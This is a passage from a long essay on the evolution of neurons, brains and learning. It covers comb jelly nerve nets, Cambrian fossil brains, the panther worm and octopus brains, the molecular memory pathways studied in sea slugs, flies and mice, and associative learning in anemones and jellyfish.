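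Ctenophore cells that digest food or line the body also have much of the machinery that ctenophore neurons share with ours. Two lineages that inherited secretory cells of this kind could each have evolved neurons from them. So the shared machinery is good evidence that ctenophore neurons and ours descend from the same type of cell, but that cell need not have been a neuron.

Anyone who accepts both a single origin and ctenophores as the first branch must also explain why sponges have no neurons. The zoologist Max Telford, in Scientific American's *Did Neurons Evolve Twice?*, finds it entirely plausible that sponges lost them, because an animal that sits still and filters its food from the water does not need a complex nervous system. Myxozoans, tiny parasitic relatives of jellyfish, almost certainly lost their neurons, but Moroz and Kohn argue that no free-living animal is known to have lost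 its nervous system.

Placozoans may have lost their neurons without becoming parasites. Schultz and colleagues cite chromosome evidence that placozoans are the closest relatives of cnidarians, and recent comparisons of gene sequences agree. If so, placozoans share the ancestor that passed neurons on to cnidarians and bilaterians, and later lost theirs. That would make it easier to believe that sponges also lost neurons without becoming parasites.

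### Do ctenophores have synapses?

Ctenophores have synapses, though some popular accounts, and even *What were the first animals?*, say they don't. The mistake comes from a discovery about one part of their nervous system.

For *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems* (2023), Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues froze a one-day-old *Mnemiopsis leidyi* under high pressure, imaged it in thin layers with an electron microscope and reconstructed its cells in three dimensions. Five neurons in the nerve net beneath the skin shared one continuous membrane, so there were no gaps between them and no synapses.

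As a check, Burkhardt and colleagues injected a membrane dye into one cell of a two-cell embryo. The dye colored only half of the resulting body, except in the nerve net, where it reached cells throughout the animal. Camillo Golgi had proposed in the nineteenth century that all nervous systems are continuous in this way. Santiago Ramón y Cajal held that they consist of separate cells, and electron microscopy later showed he was right about other animals.

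The same images show many synapses outside the net. Some sensory cells form synapses onto the net, and it forms synapses onto the cells that drive the combs. Moroz also noted that only 5 of the 33 reconstructed neurons belonged to the fused net.

A wiring map of the organ that ctenophores use to sense gravity has since revealed many more synapses. In this organ, a small weight rests on four tufts of cilia. *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* (Jokura, Jasek and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,011 cells in and around the organ of a five-day-old *Mnemiopsis* and identifies 396 synapses. Most of these belong to three neurons, each a fused cell with several nuclei. The largest connects to all four tufts, and each of the smaller ones connects to two. These fused neurons still form synapses with one another and with other cells.

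Jokura and colleagues also filmed the cilia at 100 frames a second. Tufts that share one of the smaller neurons stopped beating almost together, while tufts on opposite sides could stop up to 2.16 seconds apart. All four tufts started again nearly at once, as expected if the largest neuron gives the signal.

Jokura and colleagues had expected the cells under the weight to send signals to the neurons, as in a reflex, but those cells only receive synapses. The circuit therefore seems to coordinate the cilia, and they suggest that coordination may have been one of neurons' first functions. They have not yet tested this explanation by destroying the neurons and observing the cilia.

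The fused net is weak evidence about how many times neurons evolved. Moroz counts it as further support for two origins, but also thinks it is probably a later specialization, since neurons fuse in some other animals too. The giant nerve fibers of squid, for example, form when the fibers of many neurons merge. If ctenophore neurons fused later, the fusion doesn't show how those neurons first arose.

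### What came before neurons

Biologists have two main accounts of which cells became neurons. In the first, neurons descend from secretory cells that influenced their neighbors by releasing chemicals. Some of these cells later grew long extensions and began signaling to particular targets. In the second, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, neurons descend from cells that could both contract like muscle and pass on signals. Both accounts could be true, as *Did Neurons Evolve Twice?* notes. The biologist Detlev Arendt suggests that different neurons in the same animal may have come from different kinds of cell.

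Hayakawa and colleagues propose a version of the secretory account that begins with digestion. Digestive cells already make enzymes that cut up proteins and release them when food arrives. If these cells also released fragments of their own proteins, and other cells came to respond to those fragments, the result would be a simple form of peptide signalling.

Placozoans, which are only a few cell layers thick, control their movements through chemical signals alone, using cells that release peptides. According to Scientific American, these cells do not use electrical impulses, and they send signals to other cells without receiving any in return. Yet their gene activity resembles that of neurons in some respects, and they contain proteins that other animals use in the structures around synapses.

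This evidence fits the secretory account well, but its interpretation depends on where placozoans belong in the family tree. The peptide cells may resemble a stage in the evolution of neurons if the ancestors of placozoans never had neurons. However, placozoans appear to be closely related to cnidarians, which would imply that they lost their neurons, and the peptide cells could then be what remains of a nervous system.

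### What each answer would show about difficulty

Whether neurons evolved once or twice, much of their toolkit is older than they are. Electrical channels and chemical secretion came before nervous systems, and Hayakawa and colleagues report that many synaptic proteins did too. Sponges have many of the proteins that other animals use on the sending side of a synapse.

Other parts are newer. Moroz and Kohn found no neurexins or neuroligins, two families of proteins that work at synapses, in the single-celled relatives of animals. They also found no genes there for the channels that directly connect neighboring animal cells. But ctenophores have no neuroligins either, so an animal can evidently build synapses without them.

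If neurons evolved twice, assembling them from existing parts was probably not a hard step. Any extremely unlikely step would have had to come earlier, in the origin of those parts, which single-celled organisms used for other purposes before neurons existed.

A second origin of neurons would not rule out the "try-once" possibility described earlier, that only a rare kind of nervous system can evolve into a human brain. Ctenophores have been evolving for as long as our lineage and have never developed a centralized brain, though perhaps they had no use for one, given how they live.

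For the reasons given earlier, even if neurons evolved only once, that would be weak evidence that they were hard to evolve. The improbable step would have to be combining the parts into a cell that carries fast electrical signals over a distance and passes them to particular targets. Nobody has shown that this combination was improbable, and it is less surprising because the parts are older than neurons.

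The biological evidence is too evenly balanced to rule out either one origin of neurons or two. Even if it favored two origins by 2 to 1, the earlier calculation would favor "easy" over "extremely hard" by only about 1.7 to 1.

Whether neurons evolved once or twice, acetylcholine, serotonin and dopamine cannot be essential to a working nervous system, even if some animals have come to depend on them. Ctenophores hunt, steer and keep their balance with a largely different set of signalling chemicals from ours. Either their nervous system used those chemicals from the start, or those chemicals replaced most of an older set and the nervous system kept working.

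## How did nerve nets become brains, and did it happen more than once?

Jellyfish, sea anemones and *Hydra* still use nerve nets to hunt. Most biologists think the first brains formed when the neurons of such a net gathered at the front of the body. How hard that step was depends partly on how much a nerve net can already do.

### What a nerve net can do

In the 1870s the naturalist George Romanes cut jellyfish into complicated patterns and found that waves of contraction still travelled around the cuts. The signal could evidently spread in any direction. The skin may have carried some of the signal, since the skin of some close relatives of these jellyfish conducts signals.

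Nerve nets have internal organization. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) describes at least three separate nets in *Hydra*, which are active during different movements. Some of them inhibit each other, so the animal alternates between behaviors. In the small jellyfish *Clytia*, neurons near captured food fold that part of the bell toward the mouth, and hunger affects how readily they do this. If several tentacles catch food at once, the jellyfish deals with them one at a time. A computer model in which neurons excite only their neighbors reproduced much of the activity seen in the living net.

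Animals with nerve nets can also learn. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) cite habituation in *Hydra*, jellyfish and sea anemones, and reports of simple associative learning in anemones.

But a net has no single place where everything the animal senses comes together. Suppose one side of an animal detects food and the other detects a predator. In a net, each side can respond locally, and the stronger response may override the other. A brain can weigh the two signals and send one command to the whole body. It can also combine memories. If an animal stores what it learned about a smell in one patch of tissue and what it learned about a texture in another, it needs a connection between the patches to use both memories together.

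Barron and colleagues argue that a centralized brain made new kinds of learning possible because layers of neurons could combine information from the senses. Worms with brains can learn about combinations of stimuli from different senses, and can learn that a cue matters in one setting but not in another. Barron and colleagues also think that complex bodies with limbs need a central controller.

No sharp line separates nerve nets from brains, though. Jokura and Jékely find some concentration of neurons in every animal that has a nerve net. *Hydra* has a ring of neurons around its mouth. Box jellyfish have four clusters connected by a ring nerve, with no single control center. Each cluster has two lensed eyes, four simpler eyes and a gravity sensor.

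### Brains in Cambrian rocks

*Fuxianhuia protensa*, an arthropod from the Chengjiang beds of southern China, lived about 518 million years ago. *Unlocking the early fossil record of the arthropod central nervous system* (Edgecombe, Ma and Strausfeld, 2015) describes a two-lobed structure in the middle of the animal's head, with tracts leading to the eyes, the antennae and a second pair of appendages. In one specimen, tiny clusters of iron minerals mark the structure, with carbon between them. Other specimens have a strong carbon signal in the same places.

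Paleontologists identify such stains as nervous tissue mainly by their shape and connections. A brain should be symmetrical and connect to the eyes. In arthropods, it should also have a hole where the gullet passes through. The nerve cord behind it should branch in each body segment.

Nervous tissue rots quickly, which makes these fossils surprising. *Decay of velvet worms (Onychophora), and bias in the fossil record* found that the nerves of these soft-bodied relatives of arthropods were among the first tissues to decay. It left open whether arthropod nerves decay more slowly, whether Chengjiang animals fossilized unusually fast, or whether paleontologists had misinterpreted the stains in the fossils. Other researchers later reinterpreted the brain of *Fuxianhuia* as a film of microbes that had spread through cavities in the rotting body.

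Edgecombe and colleagues suspected that the decay experiments were misleading because they left out mud. They buried marine worms in wet clay, pressed them under weights and cracked the dried clay open months later. The nerve cord had survived, along with its separate clusters of neurons. Flattened cockroach brains also kept their outlines. The researchers acknowledge that drying out in clay for a few months is not the same as fossilization.

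The best evidence against the microbe theory comes from another arthropod, *Alalcomenaeus*. *Proclivity of nervous system preservation in Cambrian Burgess Shale-type deposits* (Ortega-Hernández, Lerosey-Aubril and Pates, 2019) compared specimens from China and two sites in the western United States, which span about 15 million years and two ancient continents. The fossils have matching nervous systems, with four eyes connected to the brain, a gap for the gullet and seven pairs of nerve bundles in the trunk. Microbes leaking from a burst gut would be unlikely to leave the same pattern at all three sites, though they may well explain some blurrier stains in other animals.

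Brains almost certainly existed in the early Cambrian, and they were probably not new. Strausfeld and colleagues place *Fuxianhuia* near the lineage of insects and crustaceans and *Alalcomenaeus* near that of spiders, partly because their brains already differed in the ways that separate those groups today. The arthropod brain must therefore be older than either fossil. But the last common ancestor of all bilaterians lived at least 50 million years earlier, even on the younger timescale, and nobody has found a fossil of its nervous system.

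### One origin or several?

One group of biologists thinks that this ancestor already had a central nervous system. EMBL's *The origin of the brain lies in a worm* presents the case made by Detlev Arendt's laboratory, which studied the marine worm *Platynereis*. As the worm's nerve cord develops, the genes *Nk2*, *Pax6* and *Dlx* are active in bands arranged from the midline outward, in the same order as in vertebrates. It seems unlikely that two lineages evolved that order separately.

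Frank Hirth and Nicholas Strausfeld argue for a single origin of the brain itself, based on many detailed similarities between arthropod and vertebrate brains. Schuster and Hirth (2023), in *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains*, looked for traces of that origin in DNA. They started with three stretches of DNA that switch on genes in the middle of both fly and vertebrate brains. They then searched the genomes of 31 species for similar stretches near the same genes, and found all three only in animals with brains.

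| Animal | Nervous system | Matching stretches, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Lancelet | Small brain with distinct regions | 3 |
| *Capitella*, a segmented worm | Brain and nerve cord | 3 |
| Octopus | Large brain | 2 |
| *C. elegans*, a roundworm | Nerve ring and cords | 2 |
| Sea urchin | Small clusters of neurons in the larva | 2 |
| Panther worm | Neurons concentrated in the head | 1 |
| Acorn worm | Mostly a nerve net | 0 |
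| Priapulid, a burrowing worm | Nerve ring and cord | 0 |

*Selected results from Schuster and Hirth.*

These stretches of DNA match up only loosely with brains. An octopus has no more of them than a sea urchin, and priapulids have none. Lineages may have lost some, or the sequences may have changed too much to recognize, but so many exceptions still make the pattern less convincing.

Other biologists think that brains or nerve cords evolved several times. Glenn Northcutt reached this view by mapping nervous systems onto the animal family tree. Jokura and Jékely complain that such studies tend to give each major group a single label, "net" or "centralized." In 2018 José Martín-Durán and colleagues compared a wider range of animals and found that the *Platynereis* arrangement of genes was far from universal. They concluded that nerve cords had probably condensed from nets more than once.

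Leonid Moroz adds comb jellies to the list. Nautilus' *Evolution May Be Drunk, But It's Serious About Making Brains* (2014) describes them as having "rudimentary brains," but that description is generous. The most likely candidate is the gravity organ, but its neurons seem mainly to coordinate cilia, and Schuster and Hirth do not count it as a brain.

Shared genes can't settle the dispute because many of them have other functions. Acorn worms have no vertebrate-like brain, but they have many of the genes that divide a vertebrate brain from front to back, and these genes are active in roughly the same order along the worm's body. Scientific American's *Worm Discovery Illuminates How Our Brains Might Have Evolved* suggests that the common ancestor of acorn worms and vertebrates may already have had the genetic groundwork for big brains.

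A more recent discovery is ambiguous in the same way. The front and back of the vertebrate brain develop from two separate populations of embryonic cells, according to research covered in Live Science's *Is the brain actually 2 nervous systems smooshed together?* An earlier version of the research, *Two parallel lineage-committed progenitors contribute to the developing brain*, reports a similar division in acorn worm embryos. The common ancestor of vertebrates and acorn worms may have used these genes and cells to form the front and back of its body, and several lineages may later have used them to build brains. Or the ancestor may have had a brain that acorn worms later lost.

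Jokura and Jékely offer a good reply to the first possibility. Nerve nets have little in common except that they are spread out, so there is no particular reason to think that the ancestor's nervous system resembled any of them. Arendt has pointed out that centralized nervous systems often share the side-to-side arrangement of genes, which acorn worms lack. A third view, which goes back to the embryologist Francis Balfour in 1880, is that both sides start the story too late. Balfour proposed that a nerve ring around the mouth, like a jellyfish's, stretched out to become the paired nerve cords of bilaterians.

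This argument is unresolved, but it matters less to how hard brains were to evolve than one might expect. Jokura and Jékely report that neurons condensed into bundles several times among acoels and their relatives, a group of small, simple worms, and spread out again in some of them. Box jellyfish have their own elaborate nerve centers. If neurons condense and spread out this readily, condensing them was probably not a hard step, whatever the bilaterian ancestor had. Evolving a brain with many specialized parts could still have been harder.

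### A brain without regions

The three-banded panther worm, *Hofstenia miamia*, is an acoel that may show what a brain looks like before it has specialized parts. It is about the size of a grain of rice and hunts other small animals. The Transmitter's *The three-banded panther worm rewrites brain evolution* (2026) describes its nervous system as more condensed than a nerve net but without the regions found in the brains of insects, mice and people.

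Chandra, Nejad and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed neural computation and the evolution of the first brains*, found that the worm's brain forms a ring just under the skin of the head. Its nerve bundles contain hundreds or thousands of fibers, compared with two or three in a typical nerve net. Worms of the same age and size differed about tenfold in the number of sensory patches in their brains. They also mapped where 24 genes were active in neurons and found the different types of neuron scattered across the brain.

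When the researchers cut the worms' heads off, the tails could not move, but the heads hunted normally. A worm that had lost the right half of its head also hunted normally before the missing part grew back. Removing the mouth impaired feeding, probably because it removed special sensory cells. Worms missing about 80% of their brains could still find a dense patch of food but not a sparse one. Worms with less brain also followed live brine shrimp less accurately.

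In another experiment the team cut the brain into pieces but left every piece attached to the body. Worms with two or four pieces found food normally. Worms with six pieces still moved in a coordinated way but no longer found the food. Chandra and colleagues infer that the brain consists of many similar circuits, that each can do most of what the whole brain does, and that they work better when they can communicate. They propose that the first brains were like this and that specialized regions came later.

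That history is less certain than the experimental results. Jokura and Jékely think the panther worm's ancestors had a more compact nervous system that later spread out. *The Acoel nervous system* describes other acoels with a two-lobed brain and nerve cords, which the panther worm lacks. Acoels may also be simplified relatives of starfish and acorn worms rather than an early branch of the bilaterians. *Neural architecture and regeneration in the acoel Hofstenia miamia* (Hulett, Potter and Srivastava, 2020), from the same laboratory as the new work, described distinct territories of cells in the worm's head. Those territories may be layers at different depths, which would fit with a brain that is much the same all the way around.

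Even if the panther worm's brain is a later simplification, it shows that an animal can hunt with a brain that has no specialized regions, and that extra brain tissue makes it hunt better. Natural selection could therefore have favored each small increase in the concentration of neurons, so a complete brain did not have to appear at once.

### The octopus built its own

The octopus is the clearest case of a large brain that evolved separately from ours. Its brain surrounds the gullet, with a large optic lobe on each side for vision, and a nerve cord runs down each arm. An octopus has roughly half a billion neurons, most of them in the arms. Clams and snails, which are also molluscs, have much smaller nervous systems.

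Octopuses and vertebrates evolved large brains independently, whether their common ancestor had a small brain or only a nerve net. If it had only a net, the octopus lineage also centralized its neurons independently. Barron and colleagues put octopuses and their relatives in the same class as vertebrates for how information flows through the brain, with several loops that work in parallel and influence one another. Insect brains, in their scheme, have loops but not this parallel arrangement. So a large brain with many interacting parts evolved at least twice, which, like the cleverness of octopuses, suggests that enlarging a brain was not the hard part.

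### Did brains have to wait for the Cambrian?

If brains appeared when they did because something in the environment changed, the delay before them is weak evidence that they required luck. The obvious candidate is a rise in oxygen. Neurons and chasing prey both use a lot of energy, so large, active hunters may have needed more oxygen than earlier seas contained. But researchers disagree about how much oxygen there was, and a shortage would probably have mattered less if the first animals with brains were tiny worms that could absorb oxygen through their skin.

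Chandra and colleagues describe a common view in which brains made hunting possible, and hunting then started an arms race between predators and prey. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka give learning a similar role. An arms race could explain why brains improved quickly and spread once they existed, but not what produced the first brain, which could still have arisen by luck.

An outside trigger should have affected several lineages at about the same time. Schuster and Hirth note that fossil nervous systems from all three main branches of bilaterians appear within a span of 20 to 35 million years in the Cambrian. That timing fits a trigger, but the three branches could also have inherited a brain from a much earlier common ancestor, because most rocks that preserve nervous tissue well are Cambrian.

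On the older molecular-clock timescale, bilaterians existed for some 130 to 150 million years before the Cambrian. If they had no brains during that time, either conditions were wrong or brains were hard to evolve. But there was no long delay to explain if they already had small brains and oxygen or predators only made those brains bigger. Small, early brains are more likely because nerve nets condensed repeatedly.

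### Computers start out centralized

Engineers never had to discover centralization. Since the 1940s, the standard computer has had a central processor that can fetch anything from a shared memory. An animal has to grow nerve fibers to bring a smell and a sight together, and then keep them supplied with energy, whereas a programmer can combine a camera image and a sound recording by referring to two addresses in memory. Even if brains had been a hard step for evolution, engineers would have had an easier way to bring information together.

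A machine with a central processor already has the hardware to pool the information it gathers, but it still needs a way to determine what to learn from it. Barron and colleagues compare the layers of neurons in a simple centralized brain to perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network, and those layers need a learning algorithm. Computer engineers often do the opposite of centralizing and spread a job across many machines so that it runs faster or survives a breakdown. Jokura and Jékely suggest that engineers could take some ideas for this from jellyfish.

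## How much of the machinery of learning do animals share?

Sea slugs, flies and mice have very different brains, but they form lasting memories with many of the same molecules. They probably inherited those molecules from a common ancestor. Learning may depend on one lucky invention that all these animals kept, or cells may have reused signalling molecules they already had.

### How a sea slug strengthens a synapse

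The sea slug *Aplysia* has only about 20,000 neurons in its central nervous system, and many are large and easy to tell apart. If something touches its siphon, the spout through which it expels water, the slug pulls in its gill. In 1983, Eric Kandel and colleagues trained slugs by touching the siphon just before shocking the tail. These slugs came to react to the touch more strongly than slugs that received touches and shocks at separate times.

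Kandel (2012), in *The molecular biology of memory*, traces much of this change to the synapse between the sensory neuron that detects the touch and the motor neuron that moves the gill. It happens roughly as follows:

1. The touch makes the sensory neuron fire, and calcium flows into it.
2. The shock makes other neurons release serotonin onto the sensory neuron. Serotonin activates an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP (cAMP), a small molecule that carries signals inside cells. The enzyme makes more cAMP if calcium has just entered, so the response is largest when the touch comes right before the shock.
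3. cAMP frees the active part of another enzyme, protein kinase A (PKA), which modifies proteins at the synapse. The sensory neuron then releases more transmitter whenever it fires. This effect lasts for minutes.
4. If the training is repeated at intervals, PKA also enters the cell's nucleus. There it activates CREB-1, a protein that switches genes on, while a partner enzyme disables CREB-2, which holds those genes back.
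5. The neuron uses the products of these genes to grow new synapses, and the memory can last for weeks.

Researchers tested these steps by triggering or blocking them. Injecting cAMP or the active part of PKA into the sensory neuron strengthened the synapse without any shock. Blocking CREB-1 prevented the long-lasting change but not the brief one. When researchers removed CREB-2, a single dose of serotonin strengthened the synapse for days instead of minutes. Most of these experiments imitated sensitization, in which a shock makes the slug more reactive in general. Conditioning uses the same pathway but also involves the calcium from step 1 and changes in the motor neuron.

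### The same pathway in flies and mice

In the 1970s, Seymour Benzer's laboratory discovered that fruit flies can learn to fear a signal that comes with a shock, and that single mutations can impair their memory. One of the best-known mutants, *rutabaga*, lacks a working form of an enzyme that makes cAMP. Another, *dunce*, has a defect in an enzyme that breaks cAMP down, so too little and too much cAMP evidently both impair memory.

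Kandel reports that most of the early fly memory mutants had faults somewhere in the cAMP pathway. The flies are especially good evidence because Benzer's group was not looking for cAMP. The group searched for forgetful flies first and identified the genes afterwards.

Mice need the pathway too. When researchers blocked PKA or mutated CREB-1, the mice had serious trouble with long-term memory for places. Synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region that mammals need for such memories, still strengthened for the first hour or so after stimulation, but the later phase of strengthening failed.

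### The NMDA receptor and Hebb's rule

Many synapses in the hippocampus detect coincidences with a different molecule from the slug's cAMP-making enzyme. The NMDA receptor is a channel in the membrane of the receiving neuron. It lets calcium in only if the sending neuron has released glutamate and the receiving neuron is already electrically active. Without that activity, a magnesium ion plugs the channel. When calcium flows in, the neuron adds more AMPA receptors, the ordinary kind of glutamate receptor, so the same signal then has a larger effect. In 1986, Richard Morris showed that rats need active NMDA receptors to learn their way around.

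The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Engineers write Hebb's rule as

$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,y,$$

where $\Delta w$ is the change in the connection's strength, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the output of the receiving neuron.

Suppose a shock adds 1 to a neuron's output, a light adds $w$, and $w$ starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first pairing of light and shock raises $w$ by 0.1 × 1 × 1, to 0.1. The second raises it by 0.1 × 1 × 1.1, to 0.21. After five pairings $w$ is 0.61, so the light alone produces more than half the response to a shock. If the light and the shock had always come separately, $w$ would still be 0.

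Hebb's rule is too simple. After 20 pairings $w$ would be 5.7 and still growing, so a brain or a program needs some way to limit it. $w$ also doesn't change when a shock comes without the light, since $x$ is then zero. Kandel stresses that animals learn from a signal mainly if it predicts the shock, and that how close together the two occur matters less. A rule that captures this must compare what happened with what the animal expected.

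The slug's enzyme responds to input from the touch together with serotonin from the shock, whether or not the motor neuron fires, so it doesn't quite follow Hebb's rule either. Dopamine plays a similar part in many animals. So slugs and mice share much of the machinery that makes a change last, but the molecules, and even the rules, that determine when a change occurs can differ.

### Older than neurons

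Some of the machinery on the receiving side of a synapse is older than animals. In vertebrates, a scaffold of proteins beneath the membrane connects receptors to the enzymes they activate. Alié and Manuel (2010), in *The backbone of the post-synaptic density originated in a unicellular ancestor*, trace its core to a common ancestor of animals and choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals. *Exploring the early origins of the synapse by comparative genomics* notes that one choanoflagellate has very few of the complete genes, but many of the same protein segments in other combinations. Early animals seem to have inherited some of the scaffold intact and evolved the rest by recombining existing protein segments.

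*A Post-Synaptic Scaffold at the Origin of the Animal Kingdom* reports a nearly complete set of these scaffold proteins in a sponge, which has no neurons. In one of the proteins, the amino acids that bind its partners are identical in sponges and humans. But the sponge has no channel-type glutamate receptors, the family that includes the NMDA receptor, and *Co-expression of synaptic genes in the sponge Amphimedon queenslandica* also rejects earlier reports that it has serotonin and dopamine receptors. The sponge therefore lacks the receptors that start the process in slugs and mice. The scaffold could be left over from neurons that sponges once had and lost, but that explanation doesn't work for choanoflagellates.

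Nervous systems acquired the gene *Arc*, a more recent part of the learning machinery, at least twice. Active mammalian neurons switch on *Arc*, and its protein helps adjust the number of AMPA receptors at synapses. The gene comes from a retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that resembles a virus and copies itself around the genome. *Arc* proteins still assemble into virus-like shells that carry the gene's RNA between cells. Flies have a similar gene whose protein does the same, but Gumna-Mikina, Andrzejewska-Romanowska and colleagues (2026), in *A retroelement-derived mammalian ARC protein exhibits selective RNA recognition*, report that the two genes evolved independently from related retrotransposons.

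It is less clear that both genes serve learning. According to *An extracellular vesicle targeting ligand that binds to Arc proteins*, synapses between fly neurons and muscles change shape with activity only if the neurons pass the RNA to the muscles. *Neurodegenerative diseases reflect the reciprocal roles played by retroelements in regulating memory* instead links the fly gene to restlessness during starvation. According to the same paper, among vertebrates and their relatives, only four-limbed animals and their descendants have *Arc*. Fish learn without it, so it can't be essential to learning in general.

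### Conditioning without a brain

Until recently, biologists had little evidence that cnidarians can learn by association. When Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher wrote *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis* (2023), they knew of only two early studies that suggested it, and nobody had replicated either. They exposed sea anemones to a light paired with a weak electric shock 20 times over 50 minutes. Ten minutes later they switched on the light alone and counted how many anemones pulled in their bodies.

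| Training | Anemones that retracted in the light |
|---|---|
| Light and shock together | 72% |
| Light and shock at separate times | 30% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |

*36 animals in each group. Before training, 19% retracted.*

The person scoring the videos did not know which group was which. In further experiments, which used software to count the animals that shortened by more than 10%, 49% of 84 trained anemones did so, compared with 24% of 82 that had received light and shock separately. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from biased scoring or from shocks making the animals more reactive.

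Later in 2023, a team led by Jan Bielecki and Anders Garm reported associative learning in the Caribbean box jellyfish, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023). These jellyfish hunt among mangrove roots and judge a root's distance by how dark it looks, which misleads them in murky water, where even nearby roots look pale. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* reports that the team put 12 jellyfish in a round tank with pale gray stripes on its wall. Over about seven minutes, their collisions fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute, and their average distance from the wall grew from 2.5 to 3.6 centimeters. Jellyfish in a tank with a plain gray wall kept colliding with it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Brainless Jellyfish Are Capable of Learning, Study Suggests*.

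The team also cut off the jellyfish's eye-bearing nerve clusters, which have about 1,000 neurons each, and showed them pale bars while giving them weak electric pulses in place of collisions. After five training sessions, the clusters responded to the bars with the signals that normally make a jellyfish swerve. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that they did not do so when the bars and pulses came separately. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs told Science News that he wanted to see more animals tested, because there were few and their performance varied. The separated clusters make the result more convincing, because animals avoiding walls by luck can't explain the clusters' signals.

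Jellyfish and anemones may have inherited associative learning from the ancestor they share with us, or they may have evolved it separately. Botton-Amiot and colleagues leave both possibilities open, because nobody has established whether cAMP, PKA and CREB play the same role in learning in cnidarians. If Moroz is right that serotonin became a transmitter only in bilaterians, at least the first step of learning in anemones must use a different chemical.

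If the shared ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians was capable of associative learning, the ability is at least as old as the split between them; otherwise, it evolved at least twice. Either possibility counts against a long wait between the evolution of neurons and that of associative learning.

### A lucky accident or reused parts?

Slugs, flies and mice share a mechanism for storing memories, but that alone barely helps us tell whether the mechanism was hard to evolve. If a single ancestor had stumbled on an extremely improbable mechanism, all its descendants would share it. They would also share it if it had been easy to evolve, because once an animal has a mechanism that works, mutations that break it are harmful and its descendants are under little pressure to evolve another. Similarly, the fact that English speakers all inherited the word "dog" hardly shows that a word for dogs is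 difficult to invent.

The other uses of these molecules are more informative. Kandel's history of the field shows that biologists first encountered several of them outside memory research.

| Molecule | Part in memory | Where biologists first found it at work |
|---|---|---|
| cAMP | Carries the signal inside the neuron | Cells responding to hormones such as adrenaline |
| CREB | Switches on genes for lasting change | Control of the gene for a hormone, somatostatin |
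| CPEB | Helps keep a strengthened synapse strong | Frog eggs, where it activates stored RNA |

Cells already had general ways to pass on a signal, make it last and switch on genes. Neurons could strengthen a busy synapse by arranging these parts in a new way, without a new kind of chemistry. The slug's enzyme and the NMDA receptor detect coincidences in different ways, so at least coincidence detection has more than one solution.

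This makes reuse the more likely explanation, though it doesn't show that the first useful arrangement was easy to find. A good test would be to identify the molecules that cnidarians use to learn. If they use a different set, a one-time accident becomes much harder to believe. Comb jellies would be an even better test if their neurons evolved separately, but Botton-Amiot and colleagues note that few people have studied how comb jellies learn.

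The origin of the pathway matters less for engineers, because a program can multiply three numbers without these molecules, however unlikely they were to evolve. Hebb wrote down his learning rule nine years before anyone discovered cAMP.

### What Hebb's rule leaves out

CREB-2 keeps most experiences from causing lasting changes, so a synapse can respond quickly without storing trivial details. The products of the genes that CREB activates travel throughout the neuron, but only synapses marked by recent activity can use them to make a lasting change. In mice, neurons with more active CREB are more likely to become part of a new fear memory, so neurons in effect compete to store it.

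Some of this may be useful to engineers. Kandel discusses a model by Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott in which synapses that switch easily learn well but also forget easily. Their solution is a series of states, each more stable than the last. But an engineer can imitate this with extra numbers, for example by giving each connection one strength that changes fast and fades and another that changes slowly and lasts. CPEB probably solves a problem that computers don't have, which is that proteins wear out in much less time than a memory lasts. Kandel proposes that CPEB preserves the memory by converting new copies of itself to its active form.

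### Are memories stored inside cells?

In *The physical basis of memory*, the psychologist Gallistel (2020) thinks neuroscientists are looking for memories in the wrong place. He argues that neurons store numbers, such as distances, in molecules, perhaps RNA. A desert ant that finds food after a winding search can run straight home, so it must keep track of its position by adding up the distance and direction of every step. A stronger link between "nest" and "food" would not encode how far apart they are.

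He estimates that an ant takes a million steps in an hour's run of one kilometer. A string of 11 RNA units can take about four million forms, enough to record one coordinate of the ant's position. Building two such strings would use fewer than 100 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, while sending a single nerve impulse takes about 100 million.

The energy argument holds even if the ant rebuilds both strings at every step, which would use about 22 million ATP in total. Speed is a bigger problem, because by Gallistel's own figures a new string takes about a fifth of a second to build, and the ant takes more than 50 steps in that time. It would have to update its position in batches or build many strings at once. Nobody has found the code or the machinery that would read it. Connection strengths can also store facts, since a trained artificial network can give the distance between two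 cities with connection strengths as its only memory.

The experimental evidence for memory inside cells is mixed. Scientific American's *Memories May Not Live in Neurons’ Synapses* covers a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, that suggested memories may be stored there. In the mid-twentieth century, James McConnell and others reported that flatworms could acquire memories by eating trained worms or receiving their RNA.

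Those claims depended on training flatworms to contract in response to a light that came before a shock. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, repeated one of the most careful old procedures and found no learning. They also found none with a newer procedure, with ultraviolet light or with a second species. They may have missed an important detail, since an earlier review counted 36 successes and seven published failures. But if the worms never learned to respond to the light, the claims of memory transfer are hard to believe.

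If Gallistel is right, a program that only adjusts connection strengths leaves out part of how brains learn, and a map of a brain's synapses would miss many of its memories. But computers already have the kind of storage he describes, and adding up an ant's steps takes only a few lines of code.

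## Can organisms without neurons learn?

Single cells, slime molds and plants have no synapses to strengthen. If they can learn anyway, the first learning rules did not depend on neurons. There is good evidence that some habituate. Researchers have argued for about a century over whether any of them can learn by association, and the newest experiments have not settled the question.

### How to tell learning from fatigue

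A cell that stops contracting in response to repeated taps may have learned to ignore them, but it may also be exhausted or injured. If the response never returns after a rest, the taps probably injured the cell. Recovery after rest doesn't rule out exhaustion, so researchers also try a different stimulus. If the cell ignores taps but still contracts fully at a flash of light, it isn't too exhausted to contract.

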